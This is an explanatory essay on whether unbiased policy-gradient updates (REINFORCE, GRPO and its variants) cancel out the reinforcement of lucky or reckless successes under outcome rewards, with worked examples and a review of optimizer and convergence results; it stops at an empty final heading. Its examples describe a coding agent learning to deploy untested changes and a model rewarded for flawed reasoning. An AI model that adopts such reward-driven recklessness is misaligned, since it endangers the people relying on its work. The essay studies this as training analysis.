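# Whether unbiased policy gradients cancel out the reinforcement of lucky successes

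## Lucky successes and how outcome rewards train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to improve performance in mathematics, programming and the use of tools such as search engines. Often the score depends only on the final result. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Outcome scores are easy to produce when a program can check the answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but they do not show which step made an attempt succeed or fail.

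Outcome rewards raise a worry about what training teaches, because they reinforce a reckless attempt that succeeds as much as a sound one. The reward depends on the outcome, not on the quality of the decisions that led to it. Suppose a coding agent deploys a change without testing it, and the change happens to work. The agent earns the same reward as one that tested first, and the update makes untested deployment more likely.

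*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a lucky guess as "mathematically identical" to a rigorous proof for the optimizer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question with a picture of two magnets that repel because their south poles face each other. The model misread the picture as a north pole facing a south pole, concluded that the magnets attract, and still chose the correct option, B. Training on the outcome alone would have rewarded that derivation.

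Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) extend the point to agents in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. A search agent can make redundant or invalid searches, still reach the right answer, and receive full credit for the whole path. The opposite error also occurs. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* that a nearly correct line of reasoning becomes less probable when its final answer is wrong.

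A common reply is that reinforcing lucky successes does no harm, because reckless attempts also fail and each failure counts against acting that way. The standard update is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the attempts the model could have made equals the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. That average accounts for how often the model tries each way of acting and how often it works. If recklessness succeeds less often than the model's attempts do overall, the update discourages it on average, and nobody has to detect the lucky successes or filter them out. Showing that a successful guess gets the same weight as a successful derivation doesn't refute this, because the average also includes the failed guesses. The reply rests on a theorem about the estimator that can be proved in a few lines.

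### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every possible next token, the network computes a logit, which can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they view it as a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability.

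Training alternates between sampling and updating. The policy receives a prompt and produces one or more complete attempts, or *rollouts*. For a mathematics problem, a rollout is the written solution; for an agent, it includes every tool call and its result. A checker then gives each rollout a number, the *reward*, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running its code against tests. The reward is binary if it can only be 1 for success or 0 for failure, and graded otherwise.

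A policy-gradient update multiplies a number that scores the rollout by the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more probable. A positive number raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the whole family of policy-gradient methods as variations on this product. In REINFORCE, the basic method, which Williams published in 1992, the number is the reward minus a *baseline*. The baseline is a reference reward, such as the average over other attempts at the same prompt, and it must not depend on the rollout being scored. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better the rollout did than the reference.

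The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, but it does change how failures affect the policy. With binary rewards and no baseline, a failed rollout has weight zero, so it doesn't directly lower any probability. Reckless behaviour then becomes less likely only because careful successes are more frequent and probabilities must add up to one. With a baseline between 0 and 1, a failure has a negative weight and directly lowers the probability of its own rollout.

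Lambert explains that methods without a second model trained to predict rewards give every token in a rollout the same advantage. A careless step in a lucky solution therefore gets as much credit as the sound steps around it. Only comparison with other rollouts, in which the careless step led to failure, can distinguish it from the sound steps.

All this aims to increase expected reward, the average over everything the policy might do. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets up the training problem this way. A learner with that goal is *risk-neutral*, meaning it ranks ways of acting by their average reward and ignores the spread. An action that always earns 0.5 is then as good as one that earns 1 on half of its attempts and 0 on the rest.

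### A careful action and a reckless one

Suppose an agent can handle a task in two ways. The careful action succeeds 60% of the time and the reckless one 30%. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. At the start, the policy chooses the reckless action in 20% of its rollouts. We can describe this policy with a single logit of about −1.39, which the sigmoid function, the two-option version of softmax, turns into a probability of 20%. On average, a hundred rollouts come out as follows.

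| Action | Rollouts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Reckless | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Both | 100 | 54 | 46 |

Six of the 54 successes, one in nine, are lucky, meaning that they came from a way of acting that succeeds less often than the available alternative. With the average reward of 0.54 as the baseline, every success has an advantage of +0.46 and every failure has an advantage of −0.54, whichever action produced it. The six reckless successes each raise the probability of recklessness, which is the source of the worry. The reply is that the fourteen reckless failures each lower it.

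Whether a success counts as lucky in this sense depends on the alternative. If the careful action succeeded only 20% of the time, the reckless one would be the better choice, and its successes would no longer count as lucky, however rash it looked. The example also treats all failures as equally bad. Outside training, an untested deployment that fails may do far more harm than a tested one that fails, but a binary reward gives both 0, and the learner has no other information about the difference.

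### The methods in use

Most training of reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its descendants. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts, conventionally 8 or 16 (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline, which it subtracts from each rollout's reward. Including the rollout's own reward in that mean only shrinks the update by a constant factor. GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the objective. Some variants skip this step. With very large groups, the average GRPO update on a prompt points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient and differs only in scale (*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, 2026).

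Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA call GRPO and its variants the mainstream approach for reasoning models. Pan (2026) gives the best count of their adoption in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, based on which methods seven open-source training frameworks included by mid-October 2026. All seven include GSPO, which corrects for outdated rollouts one whole response at a time. Six include Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and six include CISPO, which limits the weight of outdated tokens without discarding them. GSPO and CISPO both compare responses within a group, as GRPO does.

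Because code in a framework is not evidence of use, Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. These give a less complete record. MiniMax-M2 used CISPO, one of the LongCat models used GSPO, and Kimi K2 kept the objective of an earlier Kimi model, but the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss gives no detail. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, compares GRPO with three of its descendants. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, calls GRPO the most common optimizer for reasoning models "at least for open LLMs". The qualification matters because developers of closed models rarely publish their training objective.

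### Luck in the attempt and luck in the response

In an overview of reinforcement learning for language models, Wolfe splits the probability of a rollout into the probability that the policy picks each action and the probability that the environment responds as it does. Chance enters through both, so a lucky success can come from either.

When a fixed checker grades a written answer, all of the luck comes from which tokens the policy happened to sample. The text so far and the next token fully determine the new state, and the same text always earns the same reward. Option B is always the right answer to the magnet question, so the luck was that a mistaken analysis ended there. Qian and colleagues test for this kind of luck by cutting a solution off near the end of its reasoning and having the model write the ending again several times. If some of the new endings are wrong, the original success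 was partly due to chance.

An agent in a changing environment can also be lucky in the conditions it meets. The same untested deployment may work on a quiet night and fail under heavy traffic. Grading adds chance too, when a checker runs a program on randomly chosen inputs or when a person or model would mark the same answer differently on a second reading. The 30% in the example could describe either a fixed action that works under 30% of conditions or a style of answering that produces a correct response in 30% of attempts.

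An unbiased update averages over luck in the world's response and luck in the model's own sampling, so the cancellation argument applies to both, but the offsetting failures come from different places. When the luck is in the world's response, repeating the same action on the same task eventually produces failures that count against it. When the model guesses on a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, guesses of A, C or D count against guessing, but the update also makes B more likely after a guess on that question. After enough repetitions, guessing reliably gives the right answer to that question. Only other questions can then count against guessing, and they do so to the extent that guessing on them depends on the same parameters.

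A checker that accepts the same wrong answer every time is a different problem, which the reply does not cover. The update correctly follows a mistaken reward, and averaging does not help because the wrong answer has no failures to offset its successes.

### What has to cancel

The question of whether lucky successes cancel may mean any of three things. The narrowest concerns the average update in a single step, taken over every set of rollouts that a fixed policy could produce. The claim that unbiased policy gradients cancel out lucky successes is about this average, and the theorem behind the claim applies to it. Actual training doesn't take this average step, because each step uses a limited number of rollouts, in which reckless successes may be over- or under-represented.

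In a training run, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. If early steps happen to sample more lucky successes than expected, they change what the policy tries next, and so change the data that later steps learn from. Unbiased gradients at every step therefore do not guarantee that the errors of separate steps offset each other over the run.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show how far a run can depart from the average. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which the right action was known exactly. When that action was rare at the start, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups in which the action would win, which they could compute before training. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the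 action. At that point, the average over runs shows a half-learned skill that no individual run has. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but the result depended on the same count for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and across several GRPO variants.

The most practical question is whether the finished model gambles, including on tasks unlike any in its training. Cancellation in the average step is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. In the example, training could cut the reckless action from 20% of rollouts to 2% and stop there, and a model with many users would still take it often. Some training tasks may also offer no careful action, which leaves training with nothing better than the reckless action to reinforce. And where a gamble earns more on average than the safe course, a risk-neutral learner will learn to gamble even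 without lucky successes.

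## Why lucky successes cancel in the average update

The proof that the standard update is unbiased uses only the definition of an average and the derivative of a logarithm. Williams published it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) for networks of units that behave randomly. The name REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", whose three factors are now called the learning rate, the advantage, and the gradient of the log-probability.

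### From expected reward to an update

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces rollout y, and R(y) for the average reward that y earns. R(y) has to be an average because random grading can give the same rollout different rewards. The expected reward J is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible rollout. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward of a given rollout, so the gradient is

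∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, which has far too many possible responses. To estimate it from samples, we have to rewrite it as an average over the policy's own rollouts. The gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Each term is now weighted by π(y), the probability of sampling y. A trainer can therefore sample one rollout y and multiply its reward by ∇log π(y) to get an estimate of the gradient. This method is REINFORCE without a baseline, and it is unbiased because the average of its estimates is exactly ∇J.

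Dividing by π(y) corrects for frequent actions appearing in more samples, as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) explain in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. A policy that seldom acts recklessly produces few reckless samples, but the division makes each one move the parameters further.

For an agent, π(y) is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. So the trainer doesn't need to know, for example, how likely an untested deployment was to meet light traffic.

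Williams also proved the result for tasks with several steps and one reward at the end. Sutton and colleagues gave a general version for tasks in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches, but their theorem shows that the gradient needs no term for that effect. The gradient depends on how often the current policy reaches each state, how its choices there respond to the parameters, and the expected return of each choice.

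### Why the baseline drops out

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds −b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) to the average update. Because π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), this term equals −b times the gradient of Σ π(y). The probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so that gradient is zero and the average update is the same for any value of b.

This argument takes the baseline b outside the sum, which is valid only if b doesn't depend on which rollout the policy produced. b may still depend on the prompt. When the trainer computes the update token by token, b may also depend on the text so far, because the next-token probabilities add up to one at every position. Sutton and colleagues note more generally that adding any function of the state leaves the gradient unchanged, though it can greatly affect the noise.

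### The example in full

The coding agent in the example succeeds 60% of the time when careful and 30% when reckless. A single logit sets the probability p that it is reckless, which starts at 20%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that logit is 1 − p = +0.8 for a reckless rollout and −p = −0.2 for a careful one. At a learning rate of 1, the logit changes by this gradient times the advantage. The table uses the average reward, 0.54, as the baseline.

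| Rollout | Probability | Advantage | Change in reckless logit | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless success | 0.06 | +0.46 | +0.368 | +0.0221 |
| Reckless failure | 0.14 | −0.54 | −0.432 | −0.0605 |
| Careful success | 0.48 | +0.46 | −0.092 | −0.0442 |
| Careful failure | 0.32 | −0.54 | +0.108 | +0.0346 |
| Average | | | | −0.0480 |

The average update lowers the reckless logit by 0.048. Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same answer. The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and raising p shifts probability from an action that succeeds 60% of the time to one that succeeds 30% of the time, so the gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.048.

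Careful failures push recklessness up more here than lucky reckless successes do. They contribute +0.0346, compared with +0.0221 from reckless successes, because they are more than five times as common. Careful successes more than offset them.

With a baseline of zero, only successes move the logit. A reckless success raises it by 0.8 and a careful success lowers it by 0.2, so the average update is 0.06 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.2, which is again −0.048. The fourteen reckless failures in every hundred rollouts now contribute nothing, and only the careful successes offset the reckless ones. The next table shows each action's contribution to this total for several baselines, along with the standard deviation of an update from a single rollout.

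| Baseline | From reckless rollouts | From careful rollouts | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.048 | −0.096 | −0.048 | 0.235 |
| 0.36 | −0.010 | −0.038 | −0.048 | 0.186 |
| 0.54 | −0.038 | −0.010 | −0.048 | 0.199 |
| 1 | −0.112 | +0.064 | −0.048 | 0.316 |

The usual explanation, that reckless failures cancel reckless successes, is true only for some baselines. With a baseline below 0.3, the updates from reckless rollouts alone make recklessness more likely on average. The theorem's guarantee covers only the total over both actions.

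In this example, the baseline that makes updates least noisy is 0.36, not the average reward. Williams notes that the baseline with the least variance generally differs from the mean, and cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which it improved learning speed only slightly. Even with a baseline of 0.36, the standard deviation of one update is almost four times the average update, so a trainer needs many rollouts to distinguish the average from the noise.

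### Only the mean reward counts

An action's rewards affect the average update only through their mean, R(y), so their spread has no effect. If the reckless and careful actions had the same mean, the average push between them would be zero, however much the rewards of either varied. Suppose the reckless action earned 10 on 3% of attempts and nothing otherwise. Its mean would still be 0.3 and the average push would still be −0.048, although a single success would now raise the logit by 7.57 instead of 0.368.

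In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, Prashanth and Fu (2022) call this the classic "risk-neutral" formulation. They illustrate its limits with a commuter who has an important early meeting and takes a road that is slower on average but rarely has huge delays. A learner that minimizes average travel time would take the other road. To make the learner choose as the commuter does, a designer has to include risk in the objective or add it as a constraint.

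Random noise in the reward averages out for the same reason. Suppose a grader tosses a coin for each mark and either adds 0.5 or subtracts 0.5. Each of the four cases splits into two equally likely ones, whose average is the original case, so the total remains −0.048. This requires the noise to average zero for every rollout. A checker that sometimes swaps right and wrong doesn't meet this condition, and it narrows the gap between the two actions' mean rewards.

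Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested learning from random outcomes by simulating 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden rate of "yes", and they drew every answer at random at that rate. A minimal model predicted the probability of "yes", and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the answer that came up. In this task, an overconfident prediction often gets a higher reward than an accurate one. If the true rate is 70%, a prediction of 99% gets a higher reward than a prediction of 70% in seven cases out of ten, but a much lower reward in the other three.

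One model used the average reward of the other rollouts in its group as the baseline. Another used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second model predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. Both learned the true rates almost exactly, with average gaps between predicted and observed frequencies of 0.002 and 0.005. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained to predict the results of real gene-perturbation experiments, the gaps were 0.040 and 0.038. In these experiments, frequent lucky successes canceled against rarer, more heavily penalized failures over whole training runs, not only in a single average step.

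With more than two actions, the cancellation is weaker than in the two-action example. The average update to an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its mean reward and the policy's overall average. Suppose the policy is careful in only 1% of rollouts, reckless in 20%, and in the other 79% does something that works one time in ten. The overall success rate is 14.5%. The average update raises the reckless logit by 0.031 and the careful one by less than 0.005. Reckless successes are lucky compared with the careful action, but the exact gradient reinforces them faster than it reinforces care. It starts to lower the reckless logit only after the policy's overall success rate passes 30%, the success rate of the reckless action.

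### What the proof assumes

Each condition in the table supports a step of the proof, and ordinary training practice can break any of them.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy produced the rollouts | The average uses the current policy's probabilities | Training on rollouts from an older policy |
| The baseline does not depend on the scored rollout | Otherwise it cannot come outside the sum | A baseline that uses the rollout's own reward |
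| No other factor in the update depends on the sampled rewards | The average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages | Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards |
| The tasks and the grading stay the same | R(y) must have one value | A checker or environment that changes during training |
| The optimizer takes plain gradient steps | The average step then equals the learning rate times the gradient | Adam, gradient-norm clipping |
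| The claim concerns the parameters after one step | The proof describes one fixed policy | Conclusions about later steps or the finished model |

GRPO's group mean breaks the condition on baselines, but it only shrinks the average update. Bay and Yearick give the factor as (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts, or seven eighths for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation is more harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that normalizing advantages by batch statistics changes the gradient's direction, and in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, GRPO with this division produced extremely overconfident predictions.

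The restriction to parameters matters even within a single step, because equal changes in a logit don't produce equal changes in probability. At a learning rate of 1, the average update takes the reckless logit from −1.386 to −1.434, which corresponds to a probability of 19.2%. Averaging the new probabilities from the four cases instead gives 19.4%. At low probabilities, a rise in the logit adds more probability than an equal fall removes, so noise slightly slows the decline of recklessness. The effect is negligible at small learning rates. Over many steps, the gap between the average and an actual run can be much larger, and Williams pointed out that a run can settle on the worse action even though every average step favours the better one.

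### Optimizers that do not take plain steps

Under Williams's theorem, the average update never points towards lower expected reward, even if each parameter has its own learning rate, provided the rates don't depend on what the policy sampled. The standard optimizers for language models violate this condition. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses a typical configuration, which combines GRPO with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, and clips the gradient at 1.0.

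Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. It is separate from the per-token clipping in PPO and GRPO. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that it introduces an "unavoidable bias" when gradients are noisy, because averaging the shortened gradients gives a different length and direction than shortening the average gradient.

Clipping can favour recklessness when failures are rare. Suppose reckless attempts succeed 95% of the time and careful ones 99%, and the policy is reckless in 10% of rollouts. With the average reward as the baseline, the average update lowers the reckless logit by 0.0036. Most of this decrease comes from reckless failures, which occur in only one rollout in 200 but lower the logit by 0.89 each. If we clip each rollout's update at 0.1, each reckless failure lowers the logit by only 0.1, and the average update raises it by 0.0003. Clipping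 has the opposite effect on a gamble that usually fails but occasionally earns a very large reward, because it shrinks the updates from the lucky successes.

Real training clips the gradient of a whole batch, after much of the noise has averaged out, so a complete reversal is less likely than in this calculation. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped step still improves the objective if the noise is bounded and the clipping threshold is large enough relative to the noise.

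Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The running average of squares includes the current gradient, so an unusually large gradient shrinks its own step. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple example in which the gradient is larger than 2 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The large gradient outweighs the two small ones combined, so plain gradient descent moves the parameter in the right direction. When Adam averages squared gradients over a very short window, it shrinks the large step so much that the small steps outweigh it, and the parameter goes to the worst permitted value.

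Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended this failure to every setting of Adam's two memory parameters. They also proved it for random gradients, with a one-in-three chance of drawing the large one, which is closer to sampling rollouts. Their large gradient is only just above 2, so the gradients nearly cancel on average. The result shows that Adam can get the direction wrong when the true average is close to zero, but it doesn't show that Adam usually does.

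Adam underweights events that are rare relative to the optimizer's memory. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studied ordinary supervised prediction with RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients. If a token appears at regular intervals as long as the memory, its predicted probability settles at 77% of the correct value. If the intervals are ten times longer, it settles at about 3% of the correct value, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help. The memory is about 20 steps at one common setting and 1,000 at another. When tokens arrived at random, the bias at long intervals was even larger.

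Kar's result suggests that Adam underweights outcomes that are rare and have a large effect on the gradient. This would reduce the influence of rare lucky successes with huge rewards, but also of rare disasters. With hundreds of rollouts in each batch, only a very rare outcome would be absent for stretches as long as Adam's memory of past gradients.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, give some reason to think that Adam's bias against rare events is small in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and accuracy was similar with both. On coding tasks with Qwen3-1.7B, plain gradient descent did better by more than eight percentage points. They also found that the divisors Adam uses for different parameters varied about 22 times less than in supervised fine-tuning, so Adam was closer to applying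 one common learning rate. But that finding compares parameters at a single moment, whereas the bias comes from changes in one parameter's gradient over time. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the two optimizers produce equally reckless models. Plain gradient descent at least removes this source of bias, apparently with little loss in performance.

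## How noise in unbiased updates compounds during training

Noise in unbiased updates can push a model's behaviour away from the direction of the average step in two ways. First, the curve that turns logits into probabilities slightly slowed the decline of recklessness in the coding-agent example, and it can reverse that decline under other conditions. Second, errors can build up from step to step. A lucky success makes the reckless action more frequent, while a failure makes it rarer, which leaves later steps with less evidence about it.

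### A falling logit and a rising probability

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The risky option's average reward is 0.05 lower. The policy chooses the risky option 10% of the time, the learning rate is 1, and the baseline is the policy's average reward, 0.495. One rollout can change the policy in three ways.

| Rollout | Probability | Change in risky logit | New probability of the risky option |
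|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, pays 1 | 0.045 | +0.4545 | 14.90% |
| Risky, pays 0 | 0.055 | −0.4455 | 6.64% |
| Safe, pays 0.5 | 0.900 | −0.0005 | 10.00% |
| Average | | −0.0045 | 10.03% |

The average logit falls by 0.0045, exactly as the theorem requires, but the average probability of the risky option rises. A lucky success and a failure move the logit by almost the same amount, but the success raises the probability by 4.9 percentage points while the failure lowers it by only 3.4, because the sigmoid gets steeper as the probability rises from a low level.

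If we repeated this step in a thousand separate runs, the risky option would become more likely in about 45 of them and slightly or much less likely in the rest. The option gains enough probability in those 45 runs to raise the average to 10.03%, so the average doesn't describe a typical run.

We can find out when this reversal happens by approximating the curve. Write p for the probability of the risky option, η for the learning rate, Δ for the gap between the options' mean rewards, σ² for the variance of the risky reward, and δ for the change in the logit. When δ is small, the new probability is about

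p + p(1 − p)δ + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)δ².

The theorem determines only the average of δ, which is −ηp(1 − p)Δ. The average of δ² can't be zero, because squares are never negative. Nearly all of it comes from risky rollouts, since the safe option's reward is so close to the baseline, and it is about η²p(1 − p)²σ². Substituting both averages gives an average change in probability of about

ηp²(1 − p)² × [½η(1 − 2p)(1 − p)σ² − Δ].

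The first term in the square brackets is the effect of noise, and the second is the effect of the gap. When p is very small, the noise effect is larger if the learning rate is above 2Δ/σ², which is twice the gap divided by the reward variance. Here the variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the threshold is about 0.40. When p is 10%, the factors (1 − 2p) and (1 − p) raise the threshold to about 0.56.

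At a learning rate of 1, noise raises the average probability of the risky option only while that probability is below about 24%. Above 50%, the factor (1 − 2p) is negative, so noise lowers the average probability. The curvature therefore favours whichever option is rare, and would favour a rare careful action in the same way if its rewards were as noisy.

Averaging several rollouts before each update weakens the effect quickly. It leaves the average change in the logit the same but divides the variance of that change by the number of rollouts.

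| Rollouts averaged per update | Average probability of the risky option after one update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.03% |
| 2 | 10.00% (just below) |
| 8 | 9.97% |
| 100 | 9.96% |
| Exact gradient | 9.96% |

The learning-rate threshold grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, so two rollouts are already enough to prevent the reversal here. Raising the learning rate in the same proportion brings the reversal back. Only rollouts that involve a given choice raise the threshold for it. If a batch contains eight rollouts for each of 64 unrelated prompts, a choice that arises on only one prompt benefits from averaging over eight rollouts, not 512.

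These learning rates apply directly to a logit, but a language model's learning rate applies to its weights, so a typical setting of around one in a million can't be compared with these thresholds. The relevant quantity is how far one rollout shifts the odds between two ways of acting.

The same tradeoff between progress and noise appears in problems with any number of actions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studies bandits, which are tasks with a single decision and a random reward. It shows that one update improves expected reward by at least the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient, minus a noise term proportional to η². Halving the learning rate therefore halves the first term but cuts the noise term to a quarter.

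They also found that the noise shrinks by itself as the policy becomes more certain, because the softmax makes each update smaller. This let them prove that a constant learning rate of Δ²/(40K^1.5R³) improves expected reward on average at every step. K is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the smallest gap between any two actions. With two actions, a gap of 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, that rate is about 0.00002. This is far smaller than the example above needs, because the guarantee has to hold for every policy and reward distribution.

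### Updates that commit to whatever the policy tries

Noise compounds when an update makes the policy repeat an action, which leads to more updates of the same kind. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call such updates "committal". They studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. This variant learns faster when the exact gradient is known, and its sampled update is still an unbiased estimate of the exact one.

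The paper's simplest example has a better option that always gives a reward of 1 and a worse one that always gives 0. The baseline is −1, so both options have a positive advantage and the policy reinforces whichever it picks. Suppose the policy starts with a 20% chance of picking the better option, and the learning rate is 1. Picking the better option raises its logit by 10, while picking the worse option lowers that logit by 1.25. The average change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.25 = +1, toward the better option, and it remains exactly +1 at every later step. Yet each choice of the worse option makes the better one less likely to be picked next. Its probability shrinks so quickly that about 72% of runs never pick it, even if training continues forever.

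In these runs, the average is correct at every step, but most individual runs fail. The average keeps rising because a minority of runs have enormous logits. Chung and colleagues prove that some runs get stuck in this way for any fixed negative baseline and any constant learning rate. They simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, from the lowest rate to the highest.

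A baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this case, because every update then favours the better option, whichever option the policy picks. As proved earlier, the baseline doesn't change the average step, but it can determine whether training succeeds over a whole run.

Two baselines can give updates the same variance and still lead to different results. In a second problem, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with less than a 1% chance of taking the best one. With the baseline that minimizes variance, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. Raising or lowering that baseline by 0.5 increases the variance equally, but all 15 runs found the best action with the higher baseline, while some failed with the lower one. The failures occur because the two lower baselines can be below 0.7, so the second-best action counts as a success and taking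 it makes the policy more likely to take it again.

The policy's average reward also worked as a baseline in all 15 runs. This is encouraging evidence for GRPO, whose group mean estimates that average. The pattern also appeared in a multi-step task where an agent had to cross rooms containing small rewards to reach a larger reward. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no reward.

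Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a measure called the *committal rate*. If the policy samples the same action at every step, its probability of choosing any other action shrinks. The committal rate is the largest power α for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. They prove that a method is guaranteed to find the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1.

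The limit is 1 because of how the probabilities of trying another action add up over successive steps. If the probability falls as 1/t, the sum is infinite and the policy will eventually try another action. If it falls as 1/t², the sum is finite and the policy may repeat the same action forever.

Ordinary softmax policy gradients have a committal rate of exactly 1. The rate is infinite for the natural policy gradient without a baseline and for a method that rescales every gradient to the same length. This result assumes noiseless rewards, so these failures come entirely from luck in which actions the policy samples. A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

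The paper connects the result to PPO, which researchers often interpret as a form of natural policy gradient, and to reinforcement learning's known sensitivity to the random seed. It also proves that a fast method that sometimes fails can still be useful if the trainer runs several copies and keeps the best. Adam may weaken the protection that plain softmax updates provide, because it enlarges the small updates that would otherwise slow the policy's commitment to an action.

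Lucky rewards add a further problem, which Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) isolate in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. They use the natural policy gradient with the policy's true average reward as the baseline. If each action always gives the same reward, no update can lower expected reward, whichever action the policy samples. If rewards are random, the policy gets worse when a bad action happens to give a high reward or a good action happens to give a low one.

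Shrinking the learning rate when the sampled action is rare or its mean reward is close to the policy's average restores the guarantee that training converges to the best action with certainty. Expected reward then improves on average at every step. The rule shows how much caution lucky successes require, but it isn't practical because it uses each action's true mean reward, which a trainer doesn't know.

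### Certain to succeed, but not by any deadline

The strongest positive result for ordinary policy gradients concerns runs of unlimited length. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers bandits with a finite number of actions, a separate logit for each action, bounded random rewards and no two actions with equal means. It proves that in this setting, with any constant learning rate, however large, the probability of the best action is certain to converge to 1, so the policy eventually recovers from every lucky success that misled it.

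The proof first shows that the policy can't keep sampling only one action forever. If it did, the updates to that action would shrink so fast that its logit would stay finite. Every other action's probability would then stay above some fixed positive number, so the policy would eventually sample another action, which is a contradiction. Because at least two actions are sampled infinitely often, the sum of the expected updates grows faster than the accumulated noise.

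A policy that starts by sampling only a worse action can take a very long time to try the better one. Suppose the policy has a single logit, the worse action always has an advantage of 1, and the policy has sampled only that action for its first 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 1, the chance that it still hasn't tried the better action by step 1,000,000 is about one in a thousand. At a learning rate of 10, it is about one in two.

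Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same delay. They used a problem with four actions, whose mean rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best policy at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The runs that succeeded reached smaller errors at the higher rates.

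Learning can also be slow at a low learning rate, because the policy has few chances to learn about a good action that starts out rare. Mei and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a problem in which the policy's shortfall in reward stays at 90% of the gap or more for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. If careful behaviour is the best action and starts out ten times rarer, the delay is ten times longer.

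The theorem also applies only to separate logits. In a language model, an update that makes one response less likely also changes the probabilities of many others through shared weights, which the paper lists as an open problem. Training also ends after a fixed number of steps, so the useful measure is how often a run has gone wrong by then.

### How low the learning rate has to be

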